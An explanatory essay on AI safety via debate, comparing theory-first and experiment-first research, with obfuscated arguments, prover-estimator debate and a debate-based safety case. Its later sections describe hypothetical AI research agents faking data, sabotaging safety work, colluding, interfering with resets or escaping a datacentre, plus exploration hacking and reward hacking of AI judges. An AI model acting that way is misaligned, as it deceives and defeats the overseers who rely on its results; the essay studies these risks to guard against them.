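# Theory-first and empirical-first research on AI safety via debate

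## What debate is and how it came to be studied in two ways

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for training and supervising AI systems. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over the answer to a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. The judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that a capable opponent can discredit a false answer more easily than a true one, so that a judge who could not work out the answer alone still rewards the honest side. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), while all three worked at OpenAI.

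Since then, some researchers, many of them in or around the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI), have mostly tried to prove theorems about which rules let an honest debater always win and whether training would find honest play. Others, at Google DeepMind and in universities, have mostly had language models debate and measured the results. The labels "theory-first" and "empirical-first" describe which kind of work someone thinks should lead. They fit people loosely, because several of these researchers have done both kinds of work and the 2018 paper contained both a theorem and an experiment.

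### A judge who cannot check the answer

Irving and colleagues began by dividing tasks into three levels of difficulty. People can demonstrate the easiest tasks, such as labelling an image, and a model can learn these by imitation. People cannot perform the next group of tasks but can recognise when they are done well. For example, few people could steer a simulated robot through a backflip, but anyone can see whether the robot did one, so a model can learn from people's ratings. In the hardest tasks, people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one even after seeing it, because the flaw may be too subtle or the explanation may use concepts they have never met.

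Human ratings become unreliable when raters cannot check the answers themselves. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup* (2020), gave the example of paying a physicist according to how good the answers look to a layperson. That scheme rewards lazy and incorrect answers, and so would using human ratings to reward an AI system with superhuman knowledge of physics. Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot check unaided.

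Debate is one such method. In its simplest form the game runs as follows:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as "the winner is whoever said the most useful true thing".
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and training pushes each to raise its own chance of winning.

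A single model can play both sides, as game-playing systems do in Go and chess. After training, the system can skip the debate by stopping after the second step and giving its answer. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues also proposed training a model to imitate the human judge and decide most debates.

"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the method with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one debater no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. By then the judge has heard almost nothing about other considerations, such as beaches or the weather in February. If Alice switched to Hawaii halfway through, she should lose, because Bali had already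 beaten her original answer, Alaska.

A debate follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments and replies. If strong opponents choose the path, its outcome should be evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, a novice at Go cannot tell which opening move is best, but can count the score at the end of a game between two strong players.

Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat whether this holds in a particular setting as an empirical question. If it does, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, and that ordinary training methods can find such an equilibrium. The rules of the game don't guarantee either outcome. They also worry that human judges tend to accept an argument more readily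 when they already believe its conclusion.

### What a weak checker can do

The theoretical case borrows from complexity theory, the study of which problems can be solved or checked with limited time, memory or questions. A standard example is satisfiability. A formula joins true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and the problem is to say whether any setting of the variables makes the whole formula true. Here is a small one:

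(x or y) and (not y or z) and (y or not z)

Three variables have eight possible settings, so anyone can try them all. A formula with 300 variables has more settings than the observable universe has atoms, and nobody knows a method that handles every such formula in reasonable time. Checking a proposed setting is still easy. If someone suggests that x, y and z are all true, the checker only has to find something true in each of the three brackets. The class NP contains problems like this, where a fast algorithm can check a solution even if it might not be able to find one. The class P contains problems that a fast algorithm can solve. "Fast" means that the algorithm runs in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question.

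The checker can also judge a debate between two players on a harder question about the same formula. Is there a choice of x such that, whatever y is, some choice of z makes the formula true? Alice says yes and Bob says no. Alice picks x, then Bob picks y, then Alice picks z, and the judge plugs in the values. Alice can win by making x true, which satisfies the first bracket, and then copying Bob's choice of y, because the other two brackets together require y and z to match. If she made x false, Bob could make y false and break the first bracket. If she had to choose z before hearing y, Bob could always win by picking the opposite value.

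The judge still makes only one pass through the formula, but under best play the verdict now settles a question about every possible sequence of moves.

With more turns, the same judge can settle questions that complexity theorists believe are even harder. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, the problems that debate can settle are those in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. The 2018 paper proves that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a polynomially long debate gives the right answer. The proof is two sentences long, because an older result already shows that every PSPACE problem can be written as an alternating formula like the one above.

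Irving and colleagues give a better sense of the scale by asking exactly how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which together fix the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts is also wrong, and Bob names one that is. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 100 rounds the dispute has shrunk to a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. Apart from that test, the judge only adds and subtracts, and Alice's best strategy is to state the true total at the start.

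The paper compares these classes to ways of training AI, with imitation corresponding to P, learning from ratings to NP, and debate to PSPACE. It presents this only as an analogy and does not expect a learning algorithm to reach all of PSPACE. It concludes from the analogy that the supervisor need not be the bottleneck. The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the debaters have unlimited computing power, because Bob has to know which half of Alice's count is the lie.

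### The experiment with handwritten digits

In 2018 dialogue systems were too weak to hold a real debate, so the paper's experiment used no language. It used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Two players see an image that is hidden from the judge. Each player names a digit, one truthfully and one falsely, and then they take turns revealing one pixel at a time, up to four or six in all. They cannot lie about a pixel, but they can choose misleading ones. The judge, a small neural network trained beforehand to recognise digits from a few random pixels, then scores the two named digits, and the player whose digit scores higher wins.

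The judge alone identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels and 48.2% from four. In the debate version, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images with six pixels and 85.2% with four. The liar had to name a false digit in advance. When the researchers removed this requirement, so that any wrong verdict counted as a win for the liar, the honest player's rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. Irving and colleagues connect this to the theory, since committing to one story reduces the number of arguments the honest side has to cover.

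This is decent evidence that honesty has an edge in this game, but fairly weak evidence about anything beyond it. The players chose pixels by tree search, simulating 10,000 continuations per move with full access to the judge. They did not learn to debate, so the experiment doesn't test whether training would find honest play. The comparison is also with random pixels, so part of the gain may come from having informed players choose what the judge sees, whether or not they argue with each other. The paper also includes an informal game between people, in which two debaters describe a hidden photograph of a cat or a dog and may each reveal one pixel. It reports that lying was extremely difficult in that game, but includes no formal study.

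### Human debates and the obfuscated argument

The next experiments used people as both debaters and judges. In the second half of 2019, an OpenAI team that included Elizabeth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving had experts, standing in for future AI systems, debate in front of non-expert judges. One debater defended the correct answer honestly and the other defended a worse one. The questions came from a book of physics puzzles called *Thinking Physics*. One is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

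The first format, free text in short turns, did not work, even with clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended not to understand them, or steered the discussion back to their strongest point. In response, the team required debaters to break an argument into a few explicit claims, choose one disputed claim, and debate only that claim until the dispute was very narrow.

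That exposed a different dodge, in which a debater could say "the iceberg" and mean the ice alone when defending one step, and the ice together with its air bubble when defending the next. So the team added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent taken from earlier in the debate, before it was clear which answer would be convenient. In theory, cross-examination also extended the class of questions debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, which covers questions whose proofs may be exponentially long. At this stage, researchers were finding faults through experiments and fixing them with new rules, some backed by proofs.

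The researchers then found a problem they could not fix. In one debate, Barnes argued both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that without friction the two jets must reach equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side could use Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue through a series of plausible steps that one jet goes farther. The honest side was fairly sure that the argument was wrong but could not say where.

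By the end of 2020 Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), had a general description of the trouble and a name for it. An obfuscated argument is a false argument that contains a small number of flawed steps, is too large to search, and is such that neither debater knows where the flaws are. Their simplest recipe comes from logic. Suppose that the dishonest debater wants to defend a false claim F:

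- Pick some unrelated statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and assert both "A" and "A implies F". Since F is false, exactly one of the two assertions is false, and nobody knows which.
- When the opponent asks for support, defend each assertion in the same manner, using a fresh statement with even odds each time. That makes four assertions, of which exactly one is false, each with equal probability.
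- Repeat. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 assertions and one of them is false.

An honest opponent who must choose which branch to challenge has an even chance of choosing correctly at each split, and so about one chance in a thousand of reaching the flaw after ten splits. The honest side can truthfully say only that there is an error somewhere.

The dishonest side can say the same about a sound argument. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. An honest debater can show that it has prime factors by running a test that detects non-primes and proving that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some value X and claims that there is no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but a debater who could reliably tell which would be able to factor the number. The dishonest debater also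 alleges that the honest proof contains a mistake, without saying where. The judge sees two long arguments, each accused of containing a hidden error. Every step that the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is nearly every step in the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano did not think the RSA-2048 example would defeat a real debate, because the honest debater could probably persuade the judge that mistakes in a short proof about testing are much easier to find than the factors of a huge number. They were more worried about physics questions because, as far as they could tell, they could construct an obfuscated argument for every one they had been studying, with no surface features that showed it was obfuscated. Honest arguments were also complicated, and two that they mapped out already had about 30 steps each with less than half of the structure filled in.

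This evidence is limited because a small group of people who knew one another built the arguments, in one subject, and they reported no systematic test of whether other experts could find the flaws. But the difficulty depends little on the details of the experiment, since it comes from the assumption that debaters can see everything. Barnes and Christiano argue that once the honest debater has limited computing power, debate can certify only conclusions that the debaters could have checked with their own resources. In the complexity analogy, debate's reach drops from PSPACE to a much smaller class called MA, where someone writes out the whole proof and a checker who can use random numbers verifies it. Barnes and Christiano had no fix, and turned to the question of when people can trust what a model has generalised from data without having it argue each case. They thought machine-learning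 experiments or theory would help answer that question better than further human experiments.

### Why theorists took it up

The human debates had in effect provided a counterexample to the way people hoped to use the 2018 theorem, and repairing the theorem's assumptions was work for theorists. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, all then at Google DeepMind, addressed the assumption in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) by designing games in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent allowed exponentially many.

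The drawback was that debaters had to write out the complete argument in a form that a human could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from 2024, explains why this is a problem. An AI system may reach an answer by a short computation whose human-checkable version is too long to write out, so theorists want rules that let debaters use the short version as a guide and write out only small parts of the long one. The natural designs for such rules are again vulnerable to obfuscated arguments.

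Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) point out in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that obfuscation arose on its own in the human experiments, which they take as a sign that debaters in training may drift towards it. Their protocol and its successors have since partly solved the problem, under restrictions on the kinds of argument allowed.

### How the experimental line began

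Experiments on debate between language models needed models that could argue. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman described a programme, developed with a collaborator at Anthropic, in which AI systems debate before human judges. He presented it as a fork of the ideas in the 2018 paper. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that, as an earlier step, his team hired half of the New York University debate team to argue before human judges.

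That study introduced the comparison that most later experiments use, between debate and consultancy. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, without an opponent. If judges do as well with a consultant as with a debate, the opponent adds nothing, a possibility the digit experiment left open. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) still uses consultancy as its baseline, with language models as debaters and a weaker model as judge.

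A more recent motive for studying debate comes from how companies train their models. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), an AI judge's verdicts supply the training reward, so developers don't have to write a separate test for every task. The weakness is reward hacking, in which the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward goes up while its answers get worse. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, then all at Google DeepMind, tested whether an opposing critic slows this down. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems under a weaker judge, with and without the critic.

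### Who does which work now

Several researchers on the theory side have recently changed organizations. Irving was chief scientist of UK AISI, whose alignment team worked on debate and ran the Alignment Project, a fund for outside research. UK AISI welcomed the fund's first 60 projects in February 2026. Irving has since founded a nonprofit called Resolution with two members of the alignment team, Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts, and researchers from Timaeus, a group that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. More of AISI's alignment researchers are joining it. Irving was already Resolution's chief scientist when Tom Reed interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast on 29 June 2026.

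Theorists at the University of Texas at Austin and at Berkeley have worked on the newest protocols. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) came out of a collaboration with Australia's AI Safety Institute, which is separate from the British one.

Most of the experiments come from Google DeepMind and academic groups. Kenton and colleagues list a good number of them, including work from 2026 that samples many candidate speeches and keeps the best, to approximate the effect of training with less compute.

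The most important people in this history appear on both lists. Pfau co-wrote *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) with Marie Davidsen Buhl, Benjamin Hilton and Irving. The paper concerns how debate could support a structured argument that a system is safe. Resolution describes its programme as a mixture of theoretical and empirical bets. Three other researchers have produced both proofs and experiments on debate.

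| Researcher | Proofs | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | The PSPACE theorem (Irving and colleagues); doubly-efficient debate (Brown-Cohen and colleagues); prover-estimator debate (Brown-Cohen and colleagues) | The digit game; the physics debates (Barnes and colleagues) |
| Paul Christiano | The PSPACE theorem; the extension to NEXP | The digit game; the physics debates |
| Jonah Brown-Cohen | Doubly-efficient and prover-estimator debate; the latest protocol, described below | Training with an opposing critic (Kenton and colleagues) |

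Brown-Cohen, who works at Google DeepMind, is currently the clearest example of a researcher who works in both ways. In August 2026 he co-authored the training study with Kenton and colleagues. In October he and three academic theorists published new rules for debate in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). That paper treats the judge as an oracle, a black box that answers questions correctly. The judge in the August study is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model that favors long answers, so the researchers had to cap the critic's word count to stop it from winning on length.

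## The case for putting theory first

The mathematics problems in the Google DeepMind training study had known answers, so the researchers could tell when the judge was wrong. AISI's alignment team is mostly concerned with future systems that will work on questions whose answers nobody can check. The team doubts that experiments on current models can show whether such systems are honest. It proposes to prove results about a training process and then test whether real training behaves like the process in the proof.

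### Between testing and full verification

*Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (Pfau, 2025) describes the usual approach as training a model on tasks where its developers can verify the answers, then using it on tasks where they can't and hoping that this works. Developers also run benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and StrongREJECT, which measures whether a model gives harmful answers. These cover some of the behaviour that matters, but it is hard to write tests in advance for every situation.

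The opposite extreme is full verification, which means proving that a particular model meets a specification on every possible input. Pfau's example is a proof that a model only ever writes safe code with no hidden backdoors. He thinks full verification would be best but looks hard to get. UK AISI gives the same two reasons for its approach in its May 2025 alignment research agenda: evidence from current models "may be too weak for sufficient safety", and full verification may be too hard.

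The team aims for something in between, an "asymptotic guarantee", which is a proof that a process will meet some specification given enough resources, such as good human data, training time and network capacity. In statistics, for example, if you flip a coin enough times, the share of heads gets as close as you like to the coin's true bias. The proof works for any coin, so nobody has to examine the coin itself. But it assumes that the flips don't influence each other, and someone still has to check that this is true and that there have been enough flips. For debate, the theorem would be that the debaters' answers are honest whenever the debaters have reached an equilibrium. Experiments would then have to show that the trained model has reached one.

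Resolution has since been more explicit about what its proofs will cover. Theorists have guarantees of this kind for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution does not aim to provide the missing proofs. It plans to prove guarantees under certain assumptions about training, and then push developers' training methods as close as possible to those assumptions. So even if the programme succeeds, the theorem may not strictly apply to the system a company deploys. How much confidence it justifies will depend on experiments that measure how far actual training departs from the assumptions.

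The guarantees also allow for some mistakes. Learning theory usually guarantees a success rate of 1 − ε, where ε is a small error rate, and treats the mistakes as random. A capable model might choose where to make its mistakes, which UK AISI regards as the worst case for safety. Even one wrong answer in a thousand matters a great deal if it always falls on a question about whether the next model is safe, rather than on a random question about formatting.

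### What experiments on current models can miss

In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving described three ways to study superintelligent systems before they exist. Researchers can train the strongest models possible and study those, which is mostly what AI companies do. They can run a small experiment that reproduces an obstacle they expect to matter later. Or they can write a mathematical model of a much stronger system and work out what would happen. His concern about the first is that today's models learn from roughly human-level data and tasks, so they provide no evidence from beyond that level.

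He gives debate as an example, saying that current models' accuracy decays after a couple of turns of arguing back and forth, whereas people can debate for hours and make dozens of points. This matters for obfuscated arguments because Barnes and Christiano's recipe hides the flaw through many rounds of splitting. If models can't argue accurately beyond two rounds, an experiment that finds no obfuscated arguments is only weak evidence that stronger debaters won't produce them. If models become able to sustain long debates, experimenters will be able to look for the problem directly, and this reason for preferring theory will become weaker.

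UK AISI raises a related problem with sandwiching, a test in which people with less expertise, helped by a model, try to match experts. Researchers can score the test only on questions that experts can answer. Those questions may be unusually easy to supervise, so the test could miss the failures that matter most. The debate experiments up to 2025 were even narrower. Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving point out in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that most of them used a single dataset of questions about long texts, QuALITY, and debates that went only a few levels deep into an argument.

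### A research agent that might sabotage its company's work

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Buhl and her co-authors sketched one to find out what would have to be true for debate to make a system safe, and which parts of the argument are missing. Their example is an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. Such an agent could fake data, run misleading experiments or put bugs in the code behind a paper. The company might then rely on the false results when trying to make its next system safe.

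In their scenario, one copy of the system only answers researchers' questions and can't run code. The main argument covers a second copy, which works in a datacentre with no outside connection. The developers send it a question, such as how a computer-using agent should store its context, and let it run for perhaps 12 hours, during which it does work that would take a person one to two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. The scenario excludes questions that involve value judgements and assumes that the system is somewhat better than people at this work, but not extremely.

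The developers train the agent by having it debate another AI system, and the debates continue after deployment. These debates cover every action the agent takes, with questions such as "is this the right next action?", and the company regularly retrains the system on the results. Before anyone uses a paper, a version of the model trained as a checker debates several times whether the paper is true, and the company discards the paper unless it passes every time.

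AISI has also tested real models for this kind of behaviour. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) evaluated whether frontier models sabotage safety research when they work as coding assistants in an AI lab. Such a test can catch a model that sabotages work under test conditions, but the safety case must also cover a model that behaves well in tests and badly elsewhere, which is why the argument depends so much on training.

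The developer has to defend four claims. The table shows what kind of evidence could support each one, and what was still missing when the sketch came out in 2025.

| Claim | What a proof or calculation could show | What tests or expert review could show | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game | Efficient players exist who are at such an equilibrium | The reward has levelled off and the outputs look reasonable | Evidence that the debaters aren't holding back better strategies |
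| At any such equilibrium, the system is wrong in at most a small share of cases | A short debate gives nearly the same answers as an exhaustive one | Judges reach the right verdict on questions with known answers | Evidence that small errors along the way wouldn't change the final answers |
| The error rate stays low after deployment | Retraining limits the total loss, if single errors are cheap | The company retrains the system often enough | A method for settings where a single error is catastrophic |
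| The system can't do unacceptable harm at that error rate | The expected number of bad actions is too small | Experts can't find a way to do serious harm with so few bad actions | An answer to slow, subtle sabotage over many runs |

### Where the argument is weakest

A reward that has stopped rising is not enough to establish the first claim, because training could stall where no small change helps either debater but a very different strategy would win. The best evidence that training can get past such points is that computers can quickly find equilibria in some games where one player moves first and every strategy fits in a table, but a debate between neural networks is not that kind of game. The debaters might also deliberately avoid strategies that training would reward, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues guess that this is the main danger, call the guess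 "mostly a hunch", and leave its evidence box blank.

The second claim relies most on theory. Since nobody can check the system's answers directly, the authors compare debate with an imaginary procedure that develops every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge about every branch. This procedure would be far too large to run, but they assume that its answers would mostly be right. A proof could then show that a short debate between good players gives nearly the same answers. Obfuscated arguments stood in the way of such a proof, and the authors were counting on prover-estimator debate, then unpublished, to deal with them.

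Even with a perfect proof, someone would have to show that the imaginary procedure gets things right. There are several reasons why it might not:

- An experienced researcher may know that an idea is promising without being able to justify it step by step, and debate can only reward what the debaters can argue for.
- Prover-estimator debate has no cross-examination to stop a debater from changing what a word means partway through, as in the iceberg debate.
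- Judges might make systematic mistakes. Random ones should average out over training, but consistent ones invite reward hacking.

The authors expect the judges to be one of the hardest parts of the case. They suggest trial debates in mathematics, where researchers can compare verdicts with the truth, but they note that the results might not carry over to other subjects. Nobody knows how much systematic error would be acceptable. The last gap under the second claim is stability, the assumption that small errors in sub-claims won't change the overall verdict. The evidence box for this is also blank. However, under prover-estimator debate, an unstable question should get no answer, so the system would be less useful but no less safe.

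The third and fourth claims depend on the setting being "low-stakes", as Christiano defined the term in 2021. Let ρ be the largest loss that one bad decision can cause, k the delay before retraining and T the total number of decisions. With a perfect training signal, the total loss compared with an aligned system grows no faster than ρk√T. If training leaves an error rate of ε′, the paper suggests adding a second term, ρε′T. When T rises from 10,000 to 1,000,000, the first term grows tenfold and the second a hundredfold, so in a long deployment nearly all the loss comes from the errors that training failed to remove.

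For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much damage as possible, and ask how many bad actions it would take to sabotage a paper. If it takes 100, an agent that takes 10,000 actions per run with an error rate of 0.1% would fall short, with about ten bad actions per run. This calculation works only if the error rate holds within each run, because an agent that behaved perfectly for nine runs and took 100 bad actions on the tenth would have the same average. Retraining during the run is supposed to prevent this, and resetting the datacentre is supposed to stop sabotage from building up over several runs. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating. They don't estimate how many bad actions real sabotage would take, and they leave for later the dangers that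 the agent smuggles out malicious code or escapes from the datacentre.

These two claims fail if a single error could be catastrophic, which the authors think is probably true of the most dangerous superhuman systems. They hope that less dangerous early systems could do useful alignment research under careful conditions before the dangerous ones arrive. They conclude that the overall argument "is not strong with current techniques."

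I think the sketch supports theory less one-sidedly than the label "theory-first" suggests.

Proofs could settle whether a short debate matches an exhaustive one, but evidence about judges, retraining and sabotage has to come from experiments and expert review.

### Why start with theory

The team's other reasons for starting with proofs are about how research makes progress. One is that theory can expose a failure before any model shows it. Obfuscated arguments are an imperfect example, because researchers first found them in experiments. But Irving told 80,000 Hours that the problem is easy to state mathematically and applies well beyond debate. He thinks it could affect other methods in which AI systems help supervise AI systems, such as constitutional AI, where a model judges outputs against written principles. Researchers would have struggled to learn how widely the problem applies from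 physics puzzles alone.

A second reason is that simple models let researchers study one feature at a time. Edmund Lau's write-up of Irving's October 2025 keynote, *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, compares them to the physicist's spherical cow and calls them "deliberately, usefully wrong." Researchers prove something about the simple model and then check whether it holds in the full system. For example, treating a human judge as an oracle lets theorists ask whether the rules of a debate are sound without first understanding human psychology, but it also removes the systematic mistakes that Buhl and her co-authors worry about.

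The keynote also argued that a single idea can transform a field. Public-key cryptography came from the realisation that operations that are easy to do but hard to undo, such as multiplying two large primes, make secure communication possible. The PCP theorem from the 1990s shows that a written proof can be put in a form where a checker who reads only a few random places will probably notice if it is wrong. That is close to what debate needs, although somebody still has to write out the whole proof. People have put only a few thousand person-years into alignment, mostly on a handful of approaches, so Irving thinks a similar idea may still be undiscovered there. However, these examples are all successes, and complexity theorists have worked on whether P equals NP since 1971 without settling it.

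Irving also argues that evidence of alignment being fundamentally hard would be useful, because governments and companies could consider it when deciding what to deploy and how much time they need. Resolution says one reason to stay independent of AI companies is that it may need to raise the alarm about such evidence. It is less clear how decision-makers would respond to a theorem about a simplified model. When Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments, theorists responded by looking for better debate rules.

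The newest reason to put theory first is that it may be easier to automate than experiments. Irving expects this because a computer can check whether a formal proof is correct, which gives AI systems a clear signal to learn from. Resolution similarly says that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments," but it accepts that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. A computer can check a proof, but it can't tell whether the proof uses the right definition of honesty. Because its theories will be simplified, Resolution expects experiments to add confidence even to a formal proof.

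### Criticism from safety engineers

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises how AI researchers have adopted safety cases. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries followed. Engineers in these industries start the safety case early in development and revise it until they retire the system. They list the hazards, reduce each risk and decide who is responsible for accepting the remaining risk.

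Feakins and colleagues argue that AI safety cases mostly rely on tests having found nothing wrong with a finished system. They contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout development, and not just because they didn't crash in tests. They warn that without that process, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document used to rubber-stamp a decision.

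Most of this criticism concerns earlier work. Feakins and colleagues mention the debate sketch only within an example, as one training technique that might provide evidence. The sketch avoids part of the problem, because its central evidence is about how developers train the system, and it covers retraining after deployment. But it doesn't cover the model's initial training, define an acceptable level of risk, or name anyone who would be responsible for accepting that risk, and a regulator would need all three.

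The alignment team could reply that it wrote the sketch to organise research. UK AISI uses such sketches to divide a large problem into smaller ones that specialists can work on separately, and a document meant to approve a deployment without scrutiny would not leave evidence boxes blank. That is a reasonable defence of the sketch as a research plan, but the criticism would apply in full if a company later filled in the boxes and used the result to justify deployment.

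The agenda also responds to the criticism that the team relies on theory alone. It says, "This isn't to say that only theoretical work is needed," and the team expects guarantees to be one part of a safety case, alongside tests of behaviour and evidence from inside the model. The agenda's open problems include running prover-estimator debates with people or current AI systems, measuring whether small errors change the outcome, and checking whether obfuscated arguments appear in AI debates at all. But UK AISI has acknowledged wide disagreement among researchers about whether such proofs are practical.

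Another objection, from a commenter on the agenda, is that some of the ideas theorists want to define precisely, such as systematic human error, may be as big a problem as alignment itself. If so, researchers can't formalise them first and apply them afterwards. The team replied with a narrower proposal, in which theorists assume that people are wrong on some unknown small share of questions and design a debate that reports uncertainty whenever errors on that share could change the answer. The team conceded that this is still a big assumption about people, and a proof can't show that it is true.

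## The case for training and testing models first

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) grant that theoretical guarantees could be more robust and more general than other kinds of evidence, but say it is unclear whether they will be ready in time. They think developers could plausibly build powerful AI by 2030, so they want methods that a company could start using at short notice, which in practice means methods that fit into the way companies already train models.

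Their plan also assumes that capabilities will grow without large jumps as developers add computing power and research effort, even if the growth is fast in calendar time. Developers could then test a method on each new model, find out which of its assumptions no longer hold, and fix it before the next model arrives. The method wouldn't have to work on an arbitrarily capable system. In an interview reproduced in the LessWrong post *rohin shah on agi safety*, Rohin Shah, who leads the team, said that the team usually looks between three months and five years ahead.

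If models improve gradually, today's tests only need to provide evidence about the next few models, which partly answers Irving's concern that current models provide no evidence about much stronger ones. But developers could still miss a failure such as obfuscated arguments when it first appears, unless they notice that verdicts are getting worse on questions whose answers they already know.

The argument about time applies to all of Google DeepMind's safety work, so it doesn't by itself favour debate experiments over debate proofs. Shah and colleagues give both theoretical and empirical reasons to concentrate on debate. Its theoretical properties let researchers study some questions before superhuman AI exists, and researchers can now use language models to see how parts of it work in practice. Shah and colleagues also call further theoretical work crucial.

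The balance has since moved towards experiments. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, reported that most of the team's effort on this kind of oversight goes into empirical work on debate, especially recently, and that the team had not yet published this work. The training study came out the following month. They also wrote that the team as a whole now focuses more on "landing things in production", but they did not give this as the reason for the shift within debate research.

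### Testing supervision before superhuman systems exist

Experiments on supervising superhuman systems are hard to run because nobody can check the systems' answers. Sandwiching gets around this by having non-experts supervise a model that is more capable than they are but less capable than experts, who can then check the answers. Kenton and colleagues trace the idea to Ajeya Cotra in 2021 and credit Bowman and colleagues with formalising it in 2022.

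Suppose a model knows more tax law than a shop owner but less than a tax lawyer. The shop owner answers tax questions by consulting the model, or by judging a debate between two copies of it, with no help from the lawyer. The lawyer then marks the answers. If they are as good as the lawyer's own, the method of supervision has made up for what the shop owner didn't know. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk from October 2024, Julian Michael said this would matter because a method that raises non-experts to the level of experts might also let experts supervise systems better than they are.

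Michael said that repeatable tests of this kind are hard to design, so researchers often use a simpler version in which the debaters' only expertise is having read a story. The debaters have read 5,000 to 8,000 words of fiction that the judge has not. Each debater argues for a different answer to a question about the story and can quote passages that the judge knows are genuine. A judge who guessed would be right half the time.

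This version makes it clear what the debaters know and the judge does not. However, Shah and colleagues point out that it doesn't weaken the judge's reasoning, whereas a future AI system may also reason better than its supervisors and be more persuasive. The alternative is to make a weaker model the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues did this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using language models as "stand-ins for human judges". Such a judge may reason so badly that its verdicts are mostly noise. It is also hard to choose the task. If it is too easy, ordinary human ratings work well enough, and if it is too hard, current models can't debate it well enough for training to get started.

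The most important question in these tests is whether judges become more accurate as debaters get better at winning, because debate has to work with debaters much stronger than today's. Michael reported that Akbir Khan and colleagues had found this trend for reading comprehension. Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, reported only limited evidence of it in their own experiments, and said that debate needs it to succeed in the long run. A proof could show that the trend holds for an idealised judge, but finding out whether it holds for real judges requires experiments.

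Irving himself made a related argument in a 2019 paper with Amanda Askell, which proposed that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability. Shah and colleagues conclude that researchers need experiments with people to find out whether humans are above that level.

The theorists' main reply, made by UK AISI, is that the questions experts can mark may be unusually easy. Sandwiching can't avoid this problem because it needs an answer key. Michael also acknowledged that his team's positive result with human debaters covered only one kind of task.

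### Why the experiments should include training

Most early experiments tested whether a judge reached better verdicts after reading a debate. Michael said in 2024 that this was still some way from the goal, because the supervisors had become more accurate but the models had not.

In Google DeepMind's training method, one player, Alice, solves a problem, and another, Bob, criticises her solution. After training, the developers keep only Alice's first answer. In a post about the study, Kenton and colleagues say that they mostly don't care what Bob does as long as Alice's answers end up correct and aligned. Bob is even allowed to lie. A test of only how well a judge follows the exchange would not measure what they are trying to improve, which is Alice's answers.

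It could also miss the main danger, because reward hacking develops during training. The researchers hypothesise that a model trained strongly against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will eventually exploit the judge's flaws unless something in the process prevents it. They can train models to find out whether an opponent is enough to prevent this.

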